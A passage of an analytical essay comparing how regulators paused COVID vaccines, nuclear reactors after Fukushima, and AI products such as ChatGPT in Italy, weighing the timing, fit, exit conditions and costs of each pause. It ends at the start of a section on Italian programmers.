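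Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response, wanted Pfizer and Moderna to apply for a compassionate use programme, which would have let doctors prescribe the vaccines to nursing-home residents while the trials continued. That would have helped the people in most danger without lowering the standard for everyone else, and it seems better than either side's preferred date.

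The argument over evidence has continued. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the FDA restricted eligibility for updated COVID vaccines in August 2025, after announcing that it would require more evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Even a much longer trial would probably have missed the blood clots reported in 2021. Among 20,000 vaccinated volunteers, researchers would expect 0.2 cases of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, however long the trial lasted. Detecting the clots took millions of doses and a system for reporting health problems after vaccination.

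### Europe suspends AstraZeneca

In early March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported blood clots in people who had recently received the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, advised countries to continue using it. In a statement on 15 March, the EMA (2021) said that clots did not seem more common in vaccinated people than in the general population, and called a special meeting of its safety committee for 18 March.

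The observation was correct, but the total number of clots was the wrong thing to check. Some patients had a rare type of clot in the veins that drain the brain, along with a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Germany had counted seven brain clots of this kind among 1.6 million vaccinated people. On 18 March the committee compared reported cases with the number that would normally occur (EMA, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021). Among people under 50, it expected 1.35 brain clots within 14 days of vaccination, and doctors had reported 12. If the expected number was about right, the probability of seeing 12 or more cases by chance was less than one in ten million.

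The committee concluded that a link was possible, that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and that doctors and patients needed a warning. Most countries resumed vaccination within days. On 7 April the EMA reported a review of 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people (EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021)), or about 3.4 cases per million. By 23 April it put the risk at one in 100,000, about three times as high, probably in part because doctors now knew what to look for.

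Whether this risk was worth taking depended on age and on how much virus was circulating. Statisticians at Cambridge's Winton Centre compared the vaccine's benefits and harms for Britain in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). The figures below are per 100,000 people vaccinated.

| Age | Clots caused by the vaccine | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks, at infection rates of March 2021 | The same, at the peak of the winter wave |
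|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 intensive-care admissions for every clot, even when infections were low. For people in their twenties, the harm slightly exceeded the benefit. The Winton Centre cautioned that the comparison leaves out less severe illness and the protection of others, and that the benefit keeps growing after 16 weeks while the risk occurs only once.

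On 7 April Britain advised offering people under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine. The EMA set no age limit, and The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* attributes the difference partly to higher infection rates on the continent. In one comparison of 28 European countries, 12 later restricted the vaccine for younger people, and Denmark stopped using it altogether. A writer in UnHerd (2021) still called the March suspensions "stupid and harmful", but admitted that the vaccine's benefits and risks were closely balanced for young people.

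The age limits do not show that suspending the vaccine for everyone was right. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) used a simple epidemic model to compare stopping the vaccine with continuing at 100,000 doses a day. They estimated that a permanent stop would cause about 9,000 extra COVID deaths in Italy and 1,200 in France. In their worst case for France, which assumed every suspected clot was fatal, continuing would kill about 300 people over 500 days. However, the model included only one vaccine and ignored age, and a permanent stop was never likely. In their simulations, shorter interruptions also caused extra deaths, which increased with the length of the stop.

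According to the Cambridge figures, postponing a million doses for people in their sixties by a week meant about 9 more intensive-care admissions at Britain's March infection rates, and about 80 at the winter peak. Infection rates in much of Europe were between those two levels. A short suspension therefore did considerable harm to older people, and regulators could have avoided most of it by suspending the vaccine only for the young.

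### The United States pauses Johnson & Johnson

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine used similar technology, a harmless virus carrying a gene from the coronavirus. On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 developed the same syndrome, out of more than 6.8 million doses given.

Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, recommended the pause partly to give the agencies time to warn doctors about treatment. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which may be dangerous for patients who developed clots after this vaccine. The danger was real, since six of the first 12 American patients with brain clots after the vaccine had initially received heparin.

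The CDC's vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), met the next day but wanted more data before voting. On 23 April they voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults. The four opponents wanted a stronger warning for women under 50. The agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning to the vaccine's fact sheets.

By then there were 15 confirmed clotting cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, compared the risk of a clot with the COVID cases that vaccination would prevent over one month. Their estimates per million doses are below.

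| Group | Clots expected | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 7 | 56 | 6 |
| Women 50 and over | 1 | 661 | 394 |
| Men 18–49 | 1 | 51 | 6 |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 760 | 471 |

Twelve of the 15 patients had needed intensive care. At the same rates, seven clots among younger women would mean about six intensive care admissions and one or two deaths. The vaccine was still better for them than no vaccine, but most Americans could by then get Pfizer's or Moderna's, for which the CDC had no reports of this syndrome.

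In the same analysis, MacNeil and colleagues estimated that 9.8 million doses, given over six months at half the earlier pace, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths. At the full earlier pace, ten days of vaccination would have been about 1.1 million doses. If none of the people who missed them had received another vaccine, the pause would have led to roughly 65 to 160 deaths and prevented about three clots. The actual number of deaths was certainly lower, because many people took another vaccine or waited ten days, but the pause is hard to justify by the clots it directly prevented.

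The case for the pause therefore depends on the warning it gave doctors. *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events Among Adult Recipients* reports 38 cases and four deaths by early July. Three deaths were reported with the first 15 cases, and only one with the 23 added since April. Better treatment may explain the lower death rate, although doctors who knew the symptoms probably also found milder cases. Critics can reply that the CDC sent doctors a health alert on the day of the pause and could have done so without stopping vaccination. Nobody has tested how many doctors would have read the alert without the front-page news coverage.

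Known cases rose from 0.9 per million doses on 13 April to 1.9 at the end of the pause and 3.0 in July. As with AstraZeneca, the first estimate was about a third of the later one. Regulators who see a handful of cases should therefore expect the estimated risk to rise as reports arrive, which is a reason to keep checking after a pause ends. In December 2021 ACIP advised Americans to choose Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine over Johnson & Johnson's (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022, *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*).

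### What the pauses did to confidence

Many critics feared that the pauses would put people off vaccination in general. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not, over 15 weeks. They looked at changes in uptake, which removes lasting differences between countries, and adjusted for dose supply. In countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower (P = 0.86), and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

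This finding is reassuring but weaker than it looks. People in countries that didn't pause also saw the news, and the comparison leaves out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed. In early 2021 most countries also had more willing people than doses, so some people could have decided against vaccination without reducing uptake.

The damage to AstraZeneca's reputation was clearer. In a YouGov poll that Jain and Lorgelly cite, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes research by Deiana and colleagues which found that Italians shifted towards Pfizer's vaccine after the suspension.

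American evidence is similar. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, analysed online surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated adults before, during and after the pause. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, by 0.4 points a day during it, and not at all afterwards, so the pause did not speed up the rise. However, willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group throughout, which raises the hesitant share even if nobody changes their mind. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy was falling before the pause, rose during it, and then levelled off.

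Willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49 per cent to 19 per cent in polls that MacNeil and colleagues reported. The drop mattered most for people who were hard to reach for a second dose. In a CDC survey of local vaccination programmes, 68 per cent had been directing the single-dose vaccine to homeless people and 64 per cent to people who could not leave home.

### Why the pauses were short

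European and American regulators already had the people and the data they needed. Doctors were reporting suspected side effects to permanent databases, EudraVigilance in Europe and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States. The EMA's safety committee and ACIP existed before the emergency. ACIP's specialist group on COVID vaccines had met weekly since April 2020 and met three times during the ten-day pause.

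The agencies also set a date for the decision almost as soon as the doubts became public. The EMA announced on 15 March that its committee would meet on 18 March "to conclude on the information gathered", and the CDC called a meeting of its advisory committee, ACIP, for the day after the pause began. Like a compulsory review of a crisis law, such a date commits officials to look at the evidence but not to resume vaccination. ACIP, for example, asked for more data on 14 April.

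These arrangements would have shortened the grounding of the 737 MAX much less than the vaccine pauses. The vaccines needed only a warning and, for some age groups, a substitute, while Boeing had to redesign its software. In both medical cases, doctors were also reporting new evidence every day, which justified waiting a few more days.

### The four questions

- Timing: the FDA's two-month rule probably delayed the first American vaccinations by two or three weeks, at a time when thousands were dying each day. Regulators reacted to the clots within days of recognising the pattern.
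- Fit: the two-month rule applied equally to nursing-home residents and healthy adults, whose risks were very different. Both pauses covered everyone, although most reported cases in Europe and all six in the United States were in younger people. Six cases are few to base an age limit on, but the European reports already showed the same pattern.
- Exit: this was the best part of the response. Standing committees reviewed the evidence on announced dates, and most countries resumed within about a week or, in the United States, ten days.
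- Cost: the two-month rule may have cost ten thousand lives or more, and the American pause at most about 160. The pauses damaged the reputation of two vaccines but apparently did little harm to vaccination overall. They gave doctors a warning about treatment and young people a reason to choose another vaccine.

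## Nuclear power after Fukushima: Germany, Japan and the United States

European regulators stopped the AstraZeneca vaccine for a few days, checked the data, and mostly let vaccination resume. Ten years earlier, Germany's government had also announced a time-limited shutdown, of its seven oldest nuclear reactors, but none of them ran again.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, all of Japan's reactors stopped within 14 months, while the United States kept its 104 reactors running and ordered extra safety equipment. Germany, Japan and the United States responded to the same accident at almost the same time, so comparing them is as close to a controlled experiment as disasters usually allow. The comparison is imperfect because Japan faces far greater earthquakes and tsunamis than Germany does.

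### What failed at Fukushima

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. An hour later this heat is still more than 1 per cent of full power, and pumps have to carry it away. On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart three reactor buildings.

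The weakness was partly specific to the site. The Onagawa plant, further north on the same coast and closer to the earthquake, stood higher above the sea and shut down safely. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not give the Japanese regulator this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. In 2009 a geologist on the regulator's own expert panel pointed to a giant tsunami that had struck the region in 869. The worst freeze in this case came before the accident, when building a higher wall or installing a few waterproof generators might have prevented the disaster.

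The questions for regulators outside Japan were fairly clear. They had to determine whether a flood or an earthquake could cut all power to their own reactors, and how long operators could then keep the fuel cool.

### Germany's three-month halt

Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power. The government and the electricity companies agreed on a phase-out in 2001 (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020), and a law of April 2002 put the agreement into effect. The law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, rather than a closing date. A reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance, but a company could move unused allowances to a newer plant.

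In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the phase-out but raised the allowances, which extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The new law was three months old when the tsunami struck.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2011 | The federal and state governments decide to halt the seven oldest reactors for three months and review all 17 |
| 17 May | The Reactor Safety Commission presents its review |
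| 30 May | The Ethics Commission reports, and the government decides to close eight reactors for good |
| 31 July | A law cancels the 2010 extension and gives every remaining reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022 |
| 15 April 2023 | The last three reactors close, a few months late because of the gas shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine |

The eighth reactor was Krümmel, near Hamburg, which was already out of service because of earlier faults.

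Comparing p × H with C gives a rough estimate of how likely an accident had to be to justify the three-month halt. Five of the seven reactors were running, and replacing their output with coal and gas for three months would have cost something like €350 million (C). Japan's government later put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion (H). The halt was therefore justified if the chance of such an accident at one of the five reactors during those months (p) was above 0.2 per cent.

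By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), with two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of such a release from five reactors over three months was below 0.02 per cent. To justify the shutdown, officials needed a reason to think that old German reactors were more than ten times as dangerous as the average. That was conceivable in the first week, since Fukushima might have exposed a flaw common to old reactors. It became less plausible as the cause became clear, and officials could have checked the reactors while they ran, as the rest of the European Union did in its "stress tests".

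The government gave the review to the Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of independent experts that advises it on nuclear safety. According to the German government (2012), the panel tested how robust each plant was against events beyond those it was built for. It found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and robustness did not vary consistently with a plant's age, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. Some older plants were very robust in places because engineers had added partly independent emergency systems.

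The panel's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, said that no plant had earned the highest grade on every criterion, The Local reported. But the review did not support a rule that closed reactors by age, and it contained no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report*. The environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, still indicated that the seven might not restart, according to DW. The halt had an end date and included an expert review, but the government then made its decision on other grounds.

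Those grounds came mainly from a second panel, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which Merkel had appointed and which worked from 4 April to 28 May. The title page of its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), lists 17 members, including a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and the head of the chemical company BASF, but no reactor engineer. The commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, arguing that less risky sources of energy existed. On 30 May, the date of the report, the government decided to close the eight reactors, and the cabinet approved the bills a week later, according to the Öko-Institut (2011), a German environmental research institute.

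### The courts and the bill

RWE, which owned the Biblis plant in the state of Hesse, obeyed the order to halt and then sued. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because the environment ministry had not given RWE enough opportunity to respond (World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*). The court also found that the ministry had exceeded its discretion (Power Magazine). The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal in a decision announced in January 2014.

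Officials using an emergency power must still be able to explain why they could not wait for a hearing, which is difficult when nobody has found a defect in the reactor. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* makes the related complaint that the states carried out the orders without independent advice on the plants' safety. World Nuclear News represents the industry, but the timing supports its complaint, since the expert review came two months after the halt.

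The permanent exit did much better in court. Three nuclear subsidiaries of large power companies and the operator of Krümmel challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in December 2016 and explained its reasoning in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). Parliament had taken away an average of 12 years' production per plant, which the judges called a very extensive interference with property. They allowed it without compensation because the extra allowances were a political grant that the companies had done nothing to earn, and the companies had held them too briefly to adapt to them.

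The judges also ruled that Parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in Germany. Nuclear power depends especially on public acceptance of its risks, so lawmakers can take into account an event that changes only the public's awareness of a risk.

The state still owed money on two points. First, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates, although Parliament had granted those allowances as compensation for the original phase-out. Second, some companies had invested in their plants between December 2010 and 16 March 2011, relying on the extension. The judges said Parliament could have avoided most of the unused allowances by ordering the closing dates differently, without delaying the end of nuclear power.

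Parliament had until June 2018 to repair the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) reports that the repair never took legal effect and that Parliament had still not met its obligation. In 2021, ten years after Parliament wrote the law in a few weeks, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and Vattenfall dropped a much larger claim before an international tribunal in Washington.

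### What replaced the electricity

In a power market, the plants with the lowest running costs sell first. Wind and solar power cost almost nothing to run and nuclear power costs little, so all three operate whenever they can. When a reactor closes, the plants with the next-lowest running costs replace its output. In Germany, these were mostly coal plants and plants in neighbouring countries. Wind turbines cannot fill the gap because they are already producing as much as the wind allows.

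In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the effect of the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each German power plant's output from demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the policy. Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and continued to do so until the data ended in 2019 (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Wholesale prices also rose.

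The authors published two sets of figures, and people often quote the older one. The 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* breaks much of this down:

- Air pollution from the extra coal burning caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year. At $7.9 million for each life, that is about $8.7 billion.
- Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year. At $50 a tonne, that is $1.8 billion.

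The published 2022 article puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, below the working paper's total, which was worth about €11 billion. Deaths from air pollution remain the largest part of the cost. The figure of 1,100 deaths therefore comes from an estimate that the economists later lowered, although it also leaves out deaths in neighbouring countries, where some of the extra coal was burned.

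### The defence of the exit

Defenders of the exit say that this calculation includes the deaths from coal but leaves out the disaster that the closures may have prevented. That objection can be tested in the same way as the three-month halt. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so they were worthwhile only if they removed at least a 1.7 to 4.6 per cent yearly chance of an accident on the scale of Fukushima. Based on the world's record, the chance for the ten or so reactors that had closed by 2019 was probably about 0.14 per cent a year. An accident might cost more in Germany, which is densely populated, but even at €1 trillion the break-even chance would be between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent a year, at least twice the historical rate. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the exit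 worthwhile.

Some members of the Ethics Commission rejected this kind of calculation. They held that a society should not accept any chance of a disaster whose damage has no clear limit in space or time. Others were willing to compare risks, but thought that wind, solar power and energy saving would prove better than nuclear power. The first argument is consistent, but it is hard to apply only to reactors, because burning coal for longer also causes climate damage without clear limits.

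Radioactive waste is a weaker argument for closing Germany's reactors early than it seems. Germany had no permanent store for its existing waste and still needs one, so the early closures reduced the amount of waste but did not remove the need to store it.

A better defence is that the economists compared the exit with reactors that kept running, although some would have closed soon anyway under the phase-out that Parliament voted for in 2002. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) records that Biblis A, Biblis B and Neckarwestheim 1, three of the seven reactors that the government halted in March 2011, had used up their 2002 allowances. Without the extension they could have continued only by taking over allowances from other plants. Measured against the 2002 law, the closures of 2011 therefore cost noticeably less than €3 billion to €8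 billion a year, and much of the estimated cost comes from the older decision. The number of deaths is the same, but part of the responsibility belongs to the government that wrote the 2002 law rather than to Merkel's.

The estimate also depends on how much renewable energy Germany would have built without the exit. Defenders of the exit point out that wind and solar output grew by more than nuclear output fell, and that coal burning declined as well. Critics answer that the new wind and solar plants would have replaced even more coal if the reactors had stayed open. The critics have the stronger argument unless the exit caused the growth in renewables. The evidence for that is weak, since the government had already set its target of 35 per cent renewable electricity by 2020 in the autumn of 2010, when it was extending the reactors' lives.

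At the other extreme, WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 early deaths. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost electricity, and that 98 per cent of those fuels were coal until 2023. Spread over the 15 years since 2011, the estimate is about 1,600 deaths a year, nearly 50 per cent more than in the working paper. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports filled part of the gap, so WePlanet's assumption about fossil fuels is probably too strong.

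By 2026 the nuclear exit had lost much of its support in German politics. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party passed the 2011 law under Merkel, told the broadcaster ARD in August that the hasty closures were partly to blame for high electricity prices, according to the Russian news report *Мерц назвал отказ от АЭС среди причин дорогого электричества в Германии* (Life.ru, 2026). The higher wholesale prices that Deschenes describes support Merz's claim, though gas became a much larger cause after 2022. In June the Polish business site Money.pl ran a headline saying that the Germans regret the decision and calling it "irreversible" (*Niemcy popełniły błąd*, 2026).

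### Japan: a halt that nobody ordered

Japan's reactors shut down one by one after March 2011, although the government never ordered them all to close. The law required every reactor to stop for inspection after at most 13 months of operation, and by custom the operator then needed the local governor's agreement to restart. After March 2011 governors refused to give it, and the last reactor stopped for inspection on 5 May 2012.

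The government did act against one plant, Hamaoka. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked its owner to shut it down because government seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the area within 30 years at 87 per cent. This request suited the hazard well. In July, however, Kan's government announced stress tests for all reactors without saying what result would allow a restart. Two reactors ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

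Japan's reactor shutdown had no defined condition for ending it. Japan replaced its discredited regulator in September 2012, and the new agency issued its safety standards in July 2013, more than two years after the accident. Companies could not know what they had to build until then. By the end of 2025 they had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident.

Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with imported gas, oil and coal, and raised their prices, by more than a third in some regions. The rises differed between regions mainly because some utilities had relied on nuclear power much more than others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and whether more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011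 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28 per cent of Japan's population, which would be about 4,600 if scaled up to the whole country.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compare deaths from higher electricity prices with deaths from the accident, which they put at 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did, if their estimate holds for the whole country. World Nuclear News repeated the conclusion in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, still reports the deaths in cold weather but no longer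 includes the comparison in its abstract.

The halt should be judged by the further accidents it might have prevented, not against the accident at Fukushima, which it could not undo. Even on that basis it looks too expensive. The government put the cost of the extra fuel at about ¥3.6 trillion in 2013, which was worth paying only if the halt removed a risk of a second Fukushima of at least 17 per cent or so a year. Japan's record of one such disaster in roughly 1,500 reactor-years implies a risk of about 3 per cent a year for 50 reactors, before counting the flood protection that companies added afterwards. Besides the fuel bill, there were the deaths from cold and probably also deaths from heat, since the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity led people to use less air conditioning and raised mortality on very hot days.

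A 3 per cent annual chance is an average, though, and the danger varied greatly from plant to plant. A plant like Hamaoka could well have been worth stopping for years, while many others could have restarted after a check of their generators and sea walls.

Officials evacuated a zone around Fukushima that grew from 3 kilometres to 20 in little more than a day, and about 50 patients from one hospital and a nearby care home died during the move or soon afterwards. Many later deaths, mainly among the old, came from months in shelters and the loss of regular care. Comparing the 1,232 deaths with the projected 130 does not show that people should have stayed, because the projection uses the doses people received after most of them had left, not the doses they would have received without an evacuation. A stronger criticism is that officials moved frail patients as fast as everyone else, without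 doctors or a destination. Those patients would almost certainly have been safer staying indoors for a few days.

### The United States: keep running, then fix

The United States had more reason than Germany to examine its reactors closely. Twenty-three of them had the same type of containment (the structure meant to hold in radiation) as the reactors that melted down in Japan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, halted none of them.

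In late March 2011 the NRC gave a task force of its own senior staff 90 days to work out what the accident meant for American plants. The task force reported in July that a similar chain of events was unlikely in the United States and that reactors could safely keep running. It also made 12 recommendations. On 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the NRC issued three orders:

- Every plant had to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing all normal power for an indefinite time. Operators would first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally equipment flown or driven in from elsewhere.
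- Plants with containments like Fukushima's, and a related type, needed reliable vents to release pressure.
- Every plant needed instruments to show the water level in the pools that hold used fuel.

The deadline for the orders was the end of 2016. The commission also told companies to recalculate the earthquake and flood hazards at each site.

These measures addressed the cause of the meltdowns, the loss of power and cooling, regardless of what triggered it. The industry estimated that its response to Fukushima cost about $4 billion. This one-time cost covered about 100 reactors and was close to the low estimate of the annual cost of Germany's nuclear exit.

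The NRC could also stop an individual plant when it had cause. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its designers had allowed for. Its two reactors shut down automatically, and the NRC let them restart in November after inspectors had looked for hidden damage.

The commission did not fully follow through on its response. In 2013 the commissioners declined to require vent filters to trap radioactive particles, which their staff had recommended. In January 2019 they voted 3 to 2 to make the 2012 orders permanent but removed a requirement for plants to protect the emergency equipment against the newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The majority argued that the NRC could deal with those hazards plant by plant, and that its rules forbade imposing new costs without showing a substantial benefit. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that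 plants would be prepared only for outdated hazards. Bloomberg counted 54 plants in 2019 that faced floods beyond those they were designed for. Before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had also recalculated the possible water level without building protection against it.

The commission responded less calmly to the danger to Americans in Japan. On 16 March 2011 it advised them to stay at least 50 miles (80 kilometres) from Fukushima, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. NRC staff had run a computer model that assumed severe damage to several reactors. The same day the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that a pool of used fuel at the plant had lost its water, which turned out to be wrong. About two million people lived within 50 miles of the plant, and many wondered what the Americans knew. Critics in the United States asked why American plants had to plan evacuations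 only within 10 miles.

The advice was defensible on the information available that day. Nobody could see into the pool, and few Americans lived in the area, so the advice caused little disruption. Japan's government privately feared something worse, and a study that Kan commissioned, finished on 25 March, considered an evacuation out to 170 kilometres. But the advice lasted too long. The United States did not narrow it to roughly the Japanese zone until October, months after engineers had confirmed that the pool still held water.

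### Panic or an old aim

Merkel's change of course in March 2011 looks like panic. Her government had extended the reactors' lives in December, then halted seven of them in March before any expert had examined them. There was also an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, which gave Germany its first Green state premier. Shortly before the vote, the press published minutes of a meeting at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, reportedly told industrialists that the election had influenced the halt. Brüderle said the minutes were mistaken.

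Panic explains the rest less well. A frightened government usually relents when the fear passes, but Germany's did not. Parliament passed the 2011 law by 513 votes to 79, and 81 per cent of Germans still supported the exit in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. Opposition to nuclear power had been a founding cause of the Green party, and the country had already lived with a phase-out law for eight years before the extension. The 2022 closing date was close to the one expected under the 2002 law. Crises often revive existing plans, and reviving this one required only one party to change its position. Merkel, a physicist, told Parliament in June 2011 that Fukushima had changed her view because such a disaster had now happened in a highly developed country.

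The aim of closing the reactors was older than the accident, but the accident determined when it prevailed and how hastily the government acted. That haste led to an unlawful order, a compensation bill of €2.4 billion, and closing dates that did not fit the companies' remaining allowances. It also kept Parliament from seriously considering closing coal plants first and reactors later, which would have reached the same end at lower cost.

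Germans reconsidered the nuclear exit when circumstances changed. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a winter of fears about gas supplies, 59 per cent of those polled for ARD thought the exit was wrong. The government had postponed the closures by three and a half months but refused to delay them again. Dismantling had begun at most of the older sites, leaving little to restart.

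### The four questions

- Timing: Japan's regulator froze before the accident, when it had a warning about tsunamis and did not press the plant's owner to act on it. Germany halted its oldest reactors in three days, before it had evidence about them. The NRC took a year to issue its orders, which was reasonable for reactors whose basic safety its task force had confirmed within four months.
- Fit: the American orders matched the hazard best, although the commissioners weakened them in 2019. Germany chose reactors by age, and its own experts then found that age was a poor guide. Japan's request to stop Hamaoka was well targeted, but the halt that followed treated every site alike.
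- Exit: Germany's three-month halt had an end date and a review, and the government set the review aside. Japan had no restart standard for more than two years. The American orders let plants run while companies did the work by a fixed deadline, so they needed no exit, but the 50-mile advice did and kept going for seven months.
- Cost: Germany's exit cost an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly in deaths from air pollution, or less if one counts from the 2002 law. The Japanese halt cost trillions of yen a year in fuel and probably thousands of lives. The American programme cost about $4 billion once, and left some risk from floods that plants had already calculated.

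## When regulators switched an AI product off: ChatGPT in Italy, Cruise and Grok

Nuclear regulators could rely on laws written for reactors, but agencies that have stopped AI products have mostly had to use laws written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against the chatbot ChatGPT in March 2023. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its road permits against the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. Indonesia and Malaysia used their rules on online content against the chatbot Grok in January 2026.

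### ChatGPT in Italy, March and April 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fixed the fault within a day. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

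The leak was only one of the Garante's grounds. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024), a later decision in the same case, lists false statements by ChatGPT about real people and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13. The Garante also found no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model.

The Garante based the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Its president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. A commentator writing for Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the order gave no reasons for the urgency. The objection is strong, because the leak was the only sudden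 event and OpenAI had already repaired it, while the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in the rest of the EU enforced the same regulation and left ChatGPT running.

OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin (2023), a European database of media law. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order and set a 30 April deadline for most of them (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023)). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, state a valid legal basis for training on it, and let users and non-users object. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

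These changes were modest, and none altered the model, which OpenAI had already trained on the disputed data. The Garante could have set the same conditions and deadline without stopping the service, because the GDPR also lets authorities order a company to comply by a fixed date. In the Garante's defence, OpenAI had no European office at the time, and the block got the company's attention quickly. The objection form also benefited people in countries whose authorities had done nothing.

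### What the block did to Italian programmers

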